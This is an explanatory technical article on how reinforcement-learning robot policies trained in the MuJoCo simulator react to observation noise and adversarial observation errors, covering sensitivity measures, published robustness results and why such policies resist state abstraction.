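# Sensitivity of MuJoCo-trained robot policies to observation noise, and why such policies resist abstraction

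## What is a MuJoCo policy, and what do noise and abstraction mean for it?

A MuJoCo policy is a function that controls a simulated robot. Many times a second, it takes in measurements, such as joint angles and velocities, and returns torques for the robot's joints. MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is the physics engine that computes how the robot moves in response. Researchers usually train these policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the function by trial and error until the robot earns a high score, in most cases for moving forward without falling.

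A policy that scores well can still react strongly to small errors in its measurements. The torques or gait may change, or the robot may fall and score lower. This sensitivity also matters when simplifying the controller, for instance to a short list of situations with one response to each, because the simpler description treats slightly different measurements as equal.

### The simulator and its tasks

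Roboti LLC first developed the MuJoCo simulator, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview*. DeepMind acquired it and made it free in October 2021, then released the source code in May 2022. The engine represents a robot by its joint positions and velocities, and finds contact forces by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve reliably. Contacts are soft, so a foot can press slightly into the floor. MuJoCo began as a tool for model-based control, in which the controller plans with a known model of the physics. Deep reinforcement learning projects started using it in 2015, with a focus on locomotion, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021).

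Most experiments use one of two task collections. The older is OpenAI's Gym, whose successor, Gymnasium, is now maintained by the Farama Foundation. The foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks, five of which recur in the research on noise: Hopper (a one-legged robot confined to a vertical plane), HalfCheetah (a planar runner), Walker2d (a planar biped), Ant (a four-legged robot in three dimensions) and Humanoid (a biped in three dimensions). *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other collection, which has its own versions of most of these bodies.

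The versions differ in size. Gymnasium's Hopper has 11 observation values and 3 torques, while the Control Suite's has 15 and 4. Gymnasium's Humanoid has 348 and 17, while the Control Suite's has 67 and 21. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page shows that only 45 of the 348 values are positions and velocities of the torso and joints; the other 303 are inertias, body velocities and forces that the simulator computes. Adding independent noise to all 348 creates a combination of readings that no actual posture would produce.

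The Control Suite and Gym also score episodes differently. In the Control Suite, each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode always lasts 1000 steps, so totals fall between 0 and 1000. Each Gym task has its own scale, and Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid end the episode when the robot falls. If noise makes the robot fall early in one of these tasks, it loses all the remaining reward, while in the Control Suite it can in principle get up and continue earning reward.

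### One control step of Hopper

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the next state follows from the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward of one episode.

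The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes an observation of eleven numbers. The first five are positions: the height and angle of the torso, and the angles of the thigh, leg and foot joints. The other six are velocities, clipped to between −10 and 10. The observation leaves out the robot's distance along the track by default, which encourages the policy to behave the same way wherever the robot is.

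Many implementations then normalise the observation. For each coordinate they subtract the running mean μ of the values met in training and divide by the running standard deviation σ:

z = (o − μ) / σ

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, explain why observations are normalised. If one coordinate ranges over [90, 100] and another over [−1, 1], the same small change in the policy's weights has a much larger effect through the first. Normalisation evens this out, but it also rescales errors, because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Hopper's torso angle must stay within 0.2 radians of upright, so its standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.2, and the division multiplies an error in that angle by about five or more. For a velocity with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the division halves the error.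 Adding noise before normalisation is therefore a different test from adding the same amount after it.

Next, the policy turns z into three torques, each between −1 and 1. A linear policy does this with one matrix multiplication, a = Mz, where M is a 3 × 11 matrix of 33 numbers. A neural network passes z through several layers with a nonlinear function between them.

The simulator applies those torques for four physics steps of 0.002 seconds, so the policy acts 125 times per simulated second. If the foot touches the ground during that time, the contact solver computes the force that pushes back. The step then earns

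r = 1 + forward velocity − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques),

where the 1 is a bonus for not having fallen. The episode stops if the torso drops to 0.7 m or leaves its permitted range of angles, and otherwise after 1000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds. A hopper that merely stands still would collect about 1000. Gymnasium's reward threshold for the task is 3800, which over a full episode requires an average speed of roughly 2.8 m/s.

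The new state supplies the next observation, so the policy and body form a closed loop. An error in one observation can change the torques, change the later motion or reduce the return, but it doesn't necessarily do all three. The return is the crudest of these measures. In the version of Humanoid that Mania and colleagues used, the bonus for staying up is 5 per step, so a robot that stands still for a whole episode gets a return close to 5000. They also found Humanoid policies that hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl, and a switch between these gaits could not be detected from the return alone.

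### The training algorithms

Four algorithms produce most of the policies in question.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects episodes with the current policy and shifts it towards the actions that did better than expected, while limiting how far each update can move it.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions random as well as for scoring well.
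- Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) also learns from stored experience, but trains a deterministic policy, and guards against over-optimism by using the lower of two learned estimates of future reward.
- Augmented random search (ARS), the method of Mania, Guy and Recht, tries random changes to the policy's weights and moves towards those that raised the return.

PPO, SAC and TD3 normally train neural networks, while ARS, as published, trains a linear policy. ARS starts with a policy matrix M of zeros. It draws a random matrix δ and runs one episode with a small multiple of δ added to M and another with it subtracted. It then moves M along δ in proportion to the first episode's return minus the second's, averaging over many draws of δ for each update.

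Linear policies performed better than most people expected. Mania and colleagues report average returns above 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest in the literature at the time. On HalfCheetah, however, ARS reached 5024 after ten million simulator steps, compared with about 11,500 for SAC. Linear policies are useful for studying noise because network depth and nonlinearity cannot cause any problems they have. Their results also vary considerably between runs. Over 100 random seeds, ARS succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on Walker2d, which is a reason for caution about any result based on one or two trained policies.

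### Observation noise and other disturbances

The standard tasks contain almost no randomness. Given the same state and torques, the simulator returns the same next state, and only the starting state varies. Gymnasium adds a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to each of Hopper's initial positions and velocities, and the range for Humanoid is twice as wide. (The Farama Foundation's overview page calls this offset Gaussian, but the pages for both robots give a uniform distribution.) The starting state varies much more for the Control Suite's Hopper, which begins in a random configuration. In *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gillen and Byl (2020) name two sources of randomness in their standard ARS training runs on Hopper, the starting offset and the random changes to the policy's weights. Neither adds error to the policy's observations. Exact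 repeatability also requires the same version of MuJoCo, because a different order of floating-point operations slightly alters the simulation, according to the Farama Foundation.

Experimenters therefore add observation noise themselves. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this with an adversary that replaces the true state s with the most damaging state from a permitted set around s. The policy acts on the false state, while the physics continues from the true one. Random noise of comparable size, such as a Gaussian draw at each step, is a milder test.

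Other disturbances look similar to observation noise but test something else. In the table below, f is the simulator's transition rule, δ is a small change to the state, and ε is a small change to the torques. For simplicity, the policy observes the whole state.

| Disturbance | Policy's output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| None | π(s) | f(s, π(s)) |
| Observation noise | π(s + δ) | f(s, π(s + δ)) |
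| State perturbation | π(s + δ) | f(s + δ, π(s + δ)) |
| Action noise | π(s) | f(s, π(s) + ε) |
| Changed physics | π(s) | f′(s, π(s)) |

Observation noise and a state perturbation of the same size produce identical torques at the first step. After a state perturbation, those torques suit the body's actual position, but under observation noise they suit a position the body is not in. The brief pushes that Gillen and Byl apply to their hopper are state perturbations, because the policy receives correct observations of their effect. Changed physics means a different mass, limb length or friction. Showing that a policy withstands pushes or a heavier torso therefore doesn't show that it withstands a faulty sensor.

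### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to a category, usually with far fewer categories than states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) illustrates this with a wide corridor divided into a grid, with the exit at the far end. Sideways position doesn't affect the best move, so merging each row of squares into a single category loses no information needed to choose that move.

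Definitions differ in what the states of one category must have in common. The version closest to the question of noise is policy irrelevance, which goes back to Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. It permits a merger only between states in which the optimal policy π\* takes the same action:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂)

Nobody knows the optimal policy for a trained robot, so the natural adaptation is to use the trained policy π instead. This also avoids a problem that Jong and Stone identified, because π has already been trained and only needs to be described. In their four-state example, grouping states by action keeps enough detail to express the best policy, but a learner given only the groups settles on a worse one.

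Exact equality is of little use when actions are continuous. For a linear Hopper policy, the observations that yield one particular set of torques generally form an eight-dimensional flat slice of the eleven-dimensional space, and there is a separate slice for every possible set of torques. Except where torques hit their limits, the exact definition gives infinitely many categories. The approximate form asks only that any two states in a category receive actions within a tolerance ε:

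φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies |π(s₁) − π(s₂)| ≤ ε, for every torque

However, being within a tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, a torque of 0.18 matches both 0.10 and 0.26, but those two differ by 0.16 and so cannot share a category. One remedy is to divide the output range into fixed-width buckets and merge states whose outputs fall into the same bucket. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with Q-values, the returns an agent expects from each available action, on two small control problems.

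Dividing torques into buckets creates two difficulties. First, the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of torques. At a bucket width of 0.1, Hopper's three torques allow 20³ = 8000 combinations, and Humanoid's seventeen, which run only from −0.4 to 0.4, allow 8¹⁷, or about two million billion, though a given policy will use only some of these. Second, when a torque is near the edge of a bucket, a tiny error in the observation can move it into another bucket. The faster the torques vary with the observation, the narrower the band of states that fits into one bucket.

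Merging states that share an action also ignores what happens next. Two states can require nearly the same torques but lead to different motions, for example if the foot is about to land in one and is well clear of the ground in the other. A stricter type of abstraction in Abel's survey, taken from earlier work by Li, Walsh and Littman, requires merged states to have the same rewards and the same chances of moving into each category, whatever the action. This preserves the later motion as well as the immediate torque, but far fewer states can be merged.

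### Three aims that share the name "simplification"

Simplifying a policy can mean using fewer states, a simpler function or a smaller network. Using fewer states means abstraction as just defined. Gillen and Byl, for example, divide Hopper's normalised state space into equal boxes and keep only the boxes the robot visits. A simpler function is a rule that a person can read or prove things about, such as a linear map, a decision tree or a short formula. A smaller network has fewer neurons or weights, so it needs less memory and computing time.

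Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The linear Hopper policy is a very simple function with only 33 weights, but its output changes with almost every change in the observation, so it does not reduce the number of states. A table with one fixed set of torques per box has finitely many states, but its output jumps at the edges of the boxes, and it may need thousands of entries. A network with nine-tenths of its weights removed can be as hard to understand as the original.

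## How is a policy's sensitivity to its input measured?

Three of the five common measures of sensitivity depend only on the policy's actions, so computing them requires only the policy and a set of states. The other two, the return and the maximal Lyapunov exponent, also require the simulator because they depend on how the robot's body responds to those actions.

For example, a controller might have one input, s, which is how far the robot leans from upright, and output the action a = tanh(8s), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The action changes steeply with s when the robot is nearly upright and reaches almost full torque once the robot leans further.

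### Average change in the action

The simplest test adds Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation σ, to every observation value and averages the squared change in the action over many draws:

E‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖²

For small noise there is a shortcut through the policy's Jacobian J, the matrix of its slopes. Entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which torque i changes with observation value j, so Hopper's Jacobian has 3 rows and 11 columns. Over a short distance the policy is nearly a straight line, and the action changes by about Jδ. When this is squared and averaged, the products of two different errors cancel because the errors are independent, and each δⱼ² averages σ². What remains is

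E‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖² ≈ σ² Σ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖²_F

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive this for image classifiers, and the algebra is the same for a policy. For a linear policy J is simply the weight matrix M, and it is the same in every state where the torques stay within their limits.

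*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) computes the norm with automatic differentiation, which gives exact slopes for a neural network. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, uses central differences on simulated robot arms, moving the observed position of an object 5 mm each way and dividing the change in the action by the distance between the two positions. A third method, Hutchinson's estimator, multiplies J by random vectors and averages the squared lengths of the results, which avoids building the whole matrix. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies it to a learned model of an environment.

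In the example controller, an error of 0.05 at s = 0 changes the action by 0.38. At s = 0.5 the same error changes it by only about 0.0004, because the torque is already close to its limit. An average over states therefore depends on how much time the robot spends in each state. If the robot spends nine-tenths of the episode at s = 0 and the rest at s = 0.5, the average change is 0.34. If those proportions are reversed, the average change is 0.04 for the same controller.

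The shortcut also fails for larger errors. The slope at s = 0 is 8, so for an error of 0.2 the shortcut predicts a change of 1.6, but the action levels off and changes by only 0.92. At s = 0.5 the slope is nearly zero, so the shortcut predicts almost no change, but an error of −0.5 would switch the torque off completely.

Malili excludes states where the noise-free policy's action reaches 0.8 of its normalised range, because clipping flattens the measured slope. This is reasonable for comparing how policies respond within their limits, but for a robot that spends most of a stride at full torque, the result would describe only a small part of its motion.

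The Jacobian should be measured at states from the robot's own episodes. Novak and colleagues found that trained classifiers were much less sensitive near their training data than at random inputs, so a Jacobian averaged over arbitrary joint angles could be misleading. They also counted how often a network's slopes change along a path through its inputs, which detects bends that a Jacobian at one point misses.

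### Largest change in the action

An average can hide a rare error that moves the action a long way. The worst-case measure allows every observation value to be wrong by up to ε and takes the largest resulting change:

max ‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖, over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

For a linear policy, the sensitivity of each torque can be calculated exactly. If each observation value can be off by at most ε, the worst error shifts every value in the direction that makes their effects on the torque add up, and the torque moves by ε Σ|Mᵢⱼ|, where M is the policy's weight matrix. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically moves it by σ√(Σ Mᵢⱼ²), because many of the errors cancel. If all n weights have the same size and σ = ε, the worst case is √n times the typical case, which is about 3 times for Hopper's 11 observation values and 19 times for Humanoid's 348. A policy with many inputs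 can therefore respond little to random noise but strongly to a worst-case error.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Zhang and colleagues bound the maximum from above and below. Their maximal action difference attack searches the box for the error that changes the action most, and the change it finds is a lower bound. The change is at its minimum at δ = 0, where the gradient is zero, so the search adds random noise to each step to move away from that point. For the upper bound, they use convex relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear unit of the network between simpler functions and uses these to calculate how far the output could move.

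Dividing by the size of the error gives the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change in a region U:

L(U) = max ‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖, over all distinct x₁ and x₂ in U

For a smooth policy, *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) treats a limit on this constant as equivalent to a limit on the spectral norm of the Jacobian J, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch an input vector. The constant depends heavily on the region of inputs considered. The example controller has L = 8 over all inputs, but L ≈ 0.02 between s = 0.45 and s = 0.55. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single constant suits every region in training, and that forcing one on the whole policy can rule out the best solution.

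Sampling pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound on L, and some of the sampled observations may be physically impossible. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) avoids impossible observations by disturbing an expert's action instead. The simulator executes the disturbed action, which produces an observation the robot can really have. The procedure uses 100 states with 64 disturbances each. The estimate is the distance between the policy's next action and the expert's, divided by the size of the disturbance. It is a ratio of action to action, so its values are not interchangeable with L as defined above.

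### Change in an action distribution

For stochastic policies, such as those that PPO and SAC train, researchers often compare the action distributions before and after the error. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. If both are Gaussian with means μ and μ′ and the same covariance matrix Σ, then

KL = ½ (μ′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ′ − μ)

so it is the squared change in the mean action, measured relative to the policy's own randomness. This makes it a poor guide to what the motors do. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in one torque gives a KL of 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.05 the same shift gives 2, a hundred times as much.

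Zhang and colleagues connect the distributions to performance through the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1 and is at most √(KL/2). They prove that the worst attack lowers the expected discounted return by no more than

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest total variation distance within the box)

The bound is a good reason to keep the distance small in training, but it is of little use for evaluating a finished policy. At γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.005.

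A deterministic policy needs different treatment because any two different actions are at the maximum distance of 1, even if they are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both actions, which makes the distance nearly proportional to the gap between them when that gap is small. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes a smoothing method that instead uses the Hellinger distance, estimated from a single sampled action.

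A policy can have low divergence and still perform poorly. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary reduces the reward of the best ordinary policy to zero but does not affect a policy that acts at random.

### Return at each noise level

The most direct way to test performance is to run whole episodes with noise and plot the average return against σ. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on Control Suite tasks without noise, then tested them with Gaussian noise from σ = 0 to σ = 1. For each combination of algorithm and task, they trained three policies and ran each for 80 episodes of 1000 steps, 240 episodes in all.

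Some evaluations report the interquartile mean, which averages the scores left after dropping the top and bottom quarters. This keeps a few unusual runs from dominating the result, but it can also hide the failures that matter most. If noise makes a robot fall in one episode out of ten, the scores from those episodes are all dropped and the reported mean hardly changes.

A worst-case version replaces random noise with false observations chosen to lower the return. In the robust Sarsa attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker holds the policy fixed and learns from its episodes to estimate the return that follows each action. At every step, the attacker searches the box for a false observation that leads the policy to take the action with the lowest estimated return. A better search might lower the actual return further, so this attack may not reach the true worst case.

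Action sensitivity alone is not enough to calculate the return. *CMR* (2026), a paper on a humanoid walking method, gives an upper bound on the lost return that is proportional to the policy's largest slope, M, times the largest observation error. But the bound also contains the factor L_f^H, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the physics and H is the number of steps. This factor is about 10²¹ when L_f = 1.05 and H = 1000. The derivation leaves out the policy's reaction to drift from earlier errors. Including it would raise the per-step growth factor from L_f to L_f(1 + M).

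### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

To measure the motion itself, which the return can miss, Young and Pugeault start two copies of the robot a tiny distance apart and track the gap between them. If sₜ and ŝₜ are their states after t steps, the maximal Lyapunov exponent is

λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

as the initial gap shrinks to zero and t grows without limit. A positive value means that the gap grows exponentially, and a negative one means that it closes.

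A simulation cannot take these limits directly. The gap soon becomes as large as the robot's normal range of motion, and then it stops growing. Benettin's method avoids this by repeatedly shrinking the gap. Young and Pugeault apply it as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and make one displaced copy for each number in the state, 18 for the Control Suite's Walker. Each copy differs from the original by 0.0001 in a single number.
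2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps, with the policy acting on each one's own state.
3. Take the difference between each copy and the original. Keep the direction of the first difference, remove from the second any part that lies along the first, and continue through the list. Without this step, all the differences would soon point in the direction of fastest growth.
4. Record the logarithm of how much each difference has grown, reset its length to 0.0001, and return to step 2.
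5. After 1000 steps, divide each sum of logarithms by 1000. The largest result is the estimate of λ₁. Repeat from 20 starting states and average.

If the largest gap doubles every 10 steps, λ₁ = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.07 per step. Its inverse, about 14 steps, is the Lyapunov time, which *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become meaningless. This is only a rough estimate, since a gap of 0.0001 growing at this rate takes about 130 steps to reach 1.

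The sum of all the exponents is the rate at which a small volume of states expands or shrinks. Young and Pugeault classify a system as chaotic when λ₁ is positive and the sum is negative, which means that nearby trajectories separate but stay within a limited region. A robot can therefore have a positive λ₁ without ever falling.

Young and Pugeault checked their settings by varying the number of 10-step blocks from 1 to 100 and the number of starts from 1 to 20, and concluded that the estimates had converged. Both ranges end at the values they used, so the check does not show what longer runs or more starts would give. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) later switched to the Jacobian method, which computes exponents from the derivatives of the closed loop, and averaged over 100 starts. The tasks in *GIFT* also ran on a different implementation of the Control Suite, so a difference between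 the two sets of figures need not come from the policies.

The state of a walking robot such as Walker includes its horizontal position. If the floor is flat and the policy doesn't observe that position, two robots that differ only in where they stand will always stay the same distance apart. The largest Lyapunov exponent then can't be below zero, however steady the gait, so a value near zero is the best possible.

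Most importantly for sensor noise, the exponent λ₁ describes a perturbation of the state, so it measures how fast a displacement grows but not how large a displacement a faulty sensor initially causes.

### Why a controller has to react

A policy that ignored its observations would score zero on all three action measures, and most robots running it would fall over. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that a fixed sequence of actions is often not enough to keep a system near a target, so the controller has to respond to the state it observes.

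The one-input controller shows how far action sensitivity and stability can come apart. Suppose that the robot's lean grows by a tenth at each step, as it would for a body tipping over, and that the action pushes it back:

sₜ₊₁ = 1.1 sₜ − 0.1 tanh(8sₜ)

Near s = 0 the controller's slope is 8, its steepest, and each step shrinks a small displacement to 0.3 of its size. The Lyapunov exponent there is ln 0.3 ≈ −1.2. Near s = 0.5 the controller hardly reacts to small differences, and the gap between two nearby states grows by almost 10 per cent per step. One false reading of 0.05 at s = 0 changes the torque by 0.38 and tips the robot by 0.038. If later readings are correct, the lean falls to 0.012 on the next step and 0.004 on the one after. The large change in torque has little lasting effect because the same steep response corrects the lean.

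In experiments on real control problems, policies that reacted more strongly to their input also performed better. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) treats the slopes of a simulated flight controller as feedback gains, which measure how strongly it corrects. Two changes to training raised those slopes, and the controller followed its target more accurately. Malili found that robot-arm policies that reacted less to a noisy object position succeeded less often. He could not tell whether the weaker reaction or the noise in training was the cause, because the amount of training noise predicted success equally well.

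### Comparing published figures

Saying that a policy withstands noise of 0.1 means little without the units. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 0.075 for Hopper, measured on normalised observations. For the torso angle, that is at most about 0.015 radians, or under one degree. If the same ε applied to raw observations, it would be 0.075 radians, or more than four degrees.

A noise level reported as 0.1 can also mean different amounts of noise. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes the Gymnasium MuJoCo tasks, describes the second parameter of its Gaussian noise as the variance, while in most tests it is the standard deviation. A variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of 0.32. The benchmark also offers uniform noise, which has a standard deviation of only 0.06 when it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

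Timing matters just as much. Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, train a robot to push boxes with both kinds of error at once:

observed position = true position + δ_episode + δ_step

δ_episode is drawn once at the start, like the error of a badly calibrated sensor, and δ_step is drawn afresh at every step, like electrical noise. The per-step errors tend to cancel, so the average of 100 of them is a tenth as large as a typical single error, whereas a fixed offset never cancels. Malili measured how far a lasting offset in the observed object position shifted the point where the gripper closed. In all 15 policies that passed his preset checks, the shift was larger than the sensitivity of their actions in fixed states had implied. The arm moves towards the false position,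 so its own posture stops providing independent evidence of where the object is.

Using a single noise level for all sensors hides large differences in how much an error in each one affects the policy. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one observation value at a time for a PPO policy on Hopper. An offset of 0.3 in the height reading cut the return from 3548 to 1501, while the same offset in the torso angle cut it only to 3469. They propose setting a separate error limit for each sensor and state, based on how much return the experimenter is willing to lose. These limits are easier to interpret for one policy, but they differ between policies, so they don't provide a common scale.

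The tests above differ in several of these respects at once:

| Test | What the experimenter changes | How long the error lasts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, attacks | All normalised observation values, within a box | New error at each step | Lowest return found |
| Young and Pugeault, noise test | All observation values, Gaussian | New error at each step | Interquartile mean return |
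| Young and Pugeault, exponent | The true state, by 0.0001 | Gap carried forward and rescaled every 10 steps | Growth rate per step |
| Chen and colleagues, Hopper | One observation value | Whole episode | Mean return |
| Malili, offset test | Observed object position, by 10 mm | Whole episode | Shift in the gripper's aim |

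## How well do trained policies cope with noisy observations?

Policies trained without observation noise usually lose little of their return when errors are small and random, but they can lose nearly all of it when an adversary chooses errors of the same size. One PPO policy on Humanoid kept its full return under random errors of up to 0.075 on every normalised observation value, but lost 83 per cent of it when an adversary chose the errors within that limit. Larger random errors also reduce return, by amounts that vary widely between tasks and sensors.

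### Random noise

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) made some of the earlier measurements in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO policies on two simulated arms, then added Gaussian noise to every observation. In Thrower, the arm throws a ball into a box, and in Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target. Returns in both tasks are negative, so closer to zero is better.

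The Thrower policy, trained on 100 different starting set-ups, had a return of −49.8 without noise. This fell to −64.2 at a noise variance of 0.1 and to −93.7 at a variance of 0.2, which is a standard deviation of 0.45. A policy trained on a single set-up scored −99.1 without noise, so noise at the higher variance cancelled most of the gain from more varied training. The Reacher policy was far more tolerant, and its return fell only from −11.4 to −14.3 at a variance of 1. The policy for Cartpole, a simpler task outside MuJoCo in which a cart balances a pole, was the most sensitive of the three. Its return fell from 122 to 67 at a variance of 0.001.

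Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared observation noise with two other disturbances on five MuJoCo tasks. One was noise in the torques, and the other was noise in the environment, meaning random changes at every step to quantities such as body mass and wind. For each algorithm and task, they trained 12 policies without noise and ran each for 20 test episodes. PPO's average returns on Walker2d were:

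| Noise level | Observation noise | Torque noise | Environment noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3724 | 3679 | 3756 |
| 0.2 | 2522 | 2096 | 3134 |
| 0.4 | 938 | 920 | 2529 |

Noise was added to the observations before normalisation, so a level of 0.2 means a typical joint-angle error of about 11 degrees. The paper calls the level a variance in one passage and a scale in others. If it is a variance, the typical error is about 26 degrees. Either way, these errors are much larger than those in most adversarial tests.

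Zhao and colleagues conclude that Walker2d policies are more sensitive to observation noise than to the other types of noise. Their PPO results support this only for the comparison with environment noise, since torque noise did at least as much damage as observation noise. The conclusion fits the other two algorithms they tested better: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a forerunner of TD3. In a score that combines the returns at all noise levels, TRPO reached 895 with observation noise and 1295 with torque noise, and DDPG reached 544 and 1115.

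Which type of noise does the most harm also depends on the task. On HalfCheetah, torque noise hurt all three algorithms more than observation noise. On a task of balancing a single pole, PPO scored 130 with observation noise, 363 with torque noise and 995 with environment noise, out of a maximum of about 1000. A balanced pole stays close to upright, so an observation error of a given size hides more of the signal. Comparisons between types of noise also depend on the chosen scales, because 0.2 radians of joint angle and 0.2 units of torque are different quantities.

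Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO and found that those with higher training returns tended to do worse under observation noise. The correlation was −0.95 on HalfCheetah and −0.76 on Walker2d, but only −0.20 on Hopper and close to zero on a double pendulum. Seven variants are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that a high return without noise is a poor reason to expect a policy to tolerate noise.

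Young and Pugeault compared SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on six Control Suite tasks (Cartpole Balance and Swingup, Walker Stand, Walk and Run, and Cheetah Run), with noise from σ = 0 to σ = 1. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. The paper plots the returns under noise but does not list the values. Its text focuses on a version of Dreamer V3 with an added stability penalty, which scored higher than the ordinary version under noise in four of the six tasks. In two of those four, Cartpole Balance and Walker Walk, the two versions' noise-free returns differed by less than 1 per cent, so the gap under noise reflects return that the ordinary version lost.

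### The state-adversarial decision process

Random errors rarely push every reading in the most harmful direction at once. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues studied the worst case using a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks a false observation from a set B(s) for each true state s. In the MuJoCo experiments, B(s) is the box of size ε around the normalised observation.

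For a fixed policy π, the return to expect from state s under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The function p gives the probability of each next state s′, and R is the reward. The false observation ŝ appears only inside π, while the physics and the reward depend on the true state s. If we start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, we converge to the true worst-case value, so the worst case can be computed exactly for a small problem with known physics. A simulated robot has too many possible states for that, so researchers have to search for harmful errors instead.

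Under an adversary, a random policy can beat every deterministic policy. There may also be no single policy that is best from every starting state, because improving the outcome from one state can worsen it from another. Ordinary decision processes normally have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show that even a policy without a neural network can be misled by false observations. An agent crosses a grid with one goal and several traps, following an exactly computed table of best moves. An adversary that can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one can repeatedly steer the agent into a trap. A policy with memory, which can compare the current observation with earlier ones, avoided almost all of the harm with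 only eight internal states.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant in the 2020 paper's bound on lost return, replacing 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] with 2/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 the constant rises only from about 19,800 to 20,000, so the bound is still too loose for judging most finished policies. However, the new version uses the average change in the action distribution over the states the policy visits, instead of the largest change in any state, which makes it much tighter for a policy that is sensitive only in rare situations.

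### How attackers choose the errors

Gradient-based attacks start from the true observation and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most reduces an estimate of future reward, returning to the allowed box if they leave it. PPO learns only how good each state is, not how good each action is, so an attack that relies on PPO's own estimate looks for a false observation that resembles a bad state. Zhang and colleagues explain that this often fails because the action that suits the bad state may do no harm in the true one. On Walker2d, this attack lowered the return only from 4620 to 4589, less than random noise did.

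The maximal action difference attack aims to cause the largest change in the action, and the robust Sarsa attack aims to cause the action with the lowest estimated return. Neither relies on PPO's own estimate, but both still treat each step separately.

A learned adversary can plan ahead. In the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, it is a second neural network, trained by PPO against a fixed policy:

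1. The adversary's network reads the true state and outputs a displacement for the observation.
2. The program clips the displaced observation to the permitted box.
3. The robot's policy acts on the false observation, and the simulator moves the true state forward.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the robot's reward, and its training algorithm adjusts the network to earn more.

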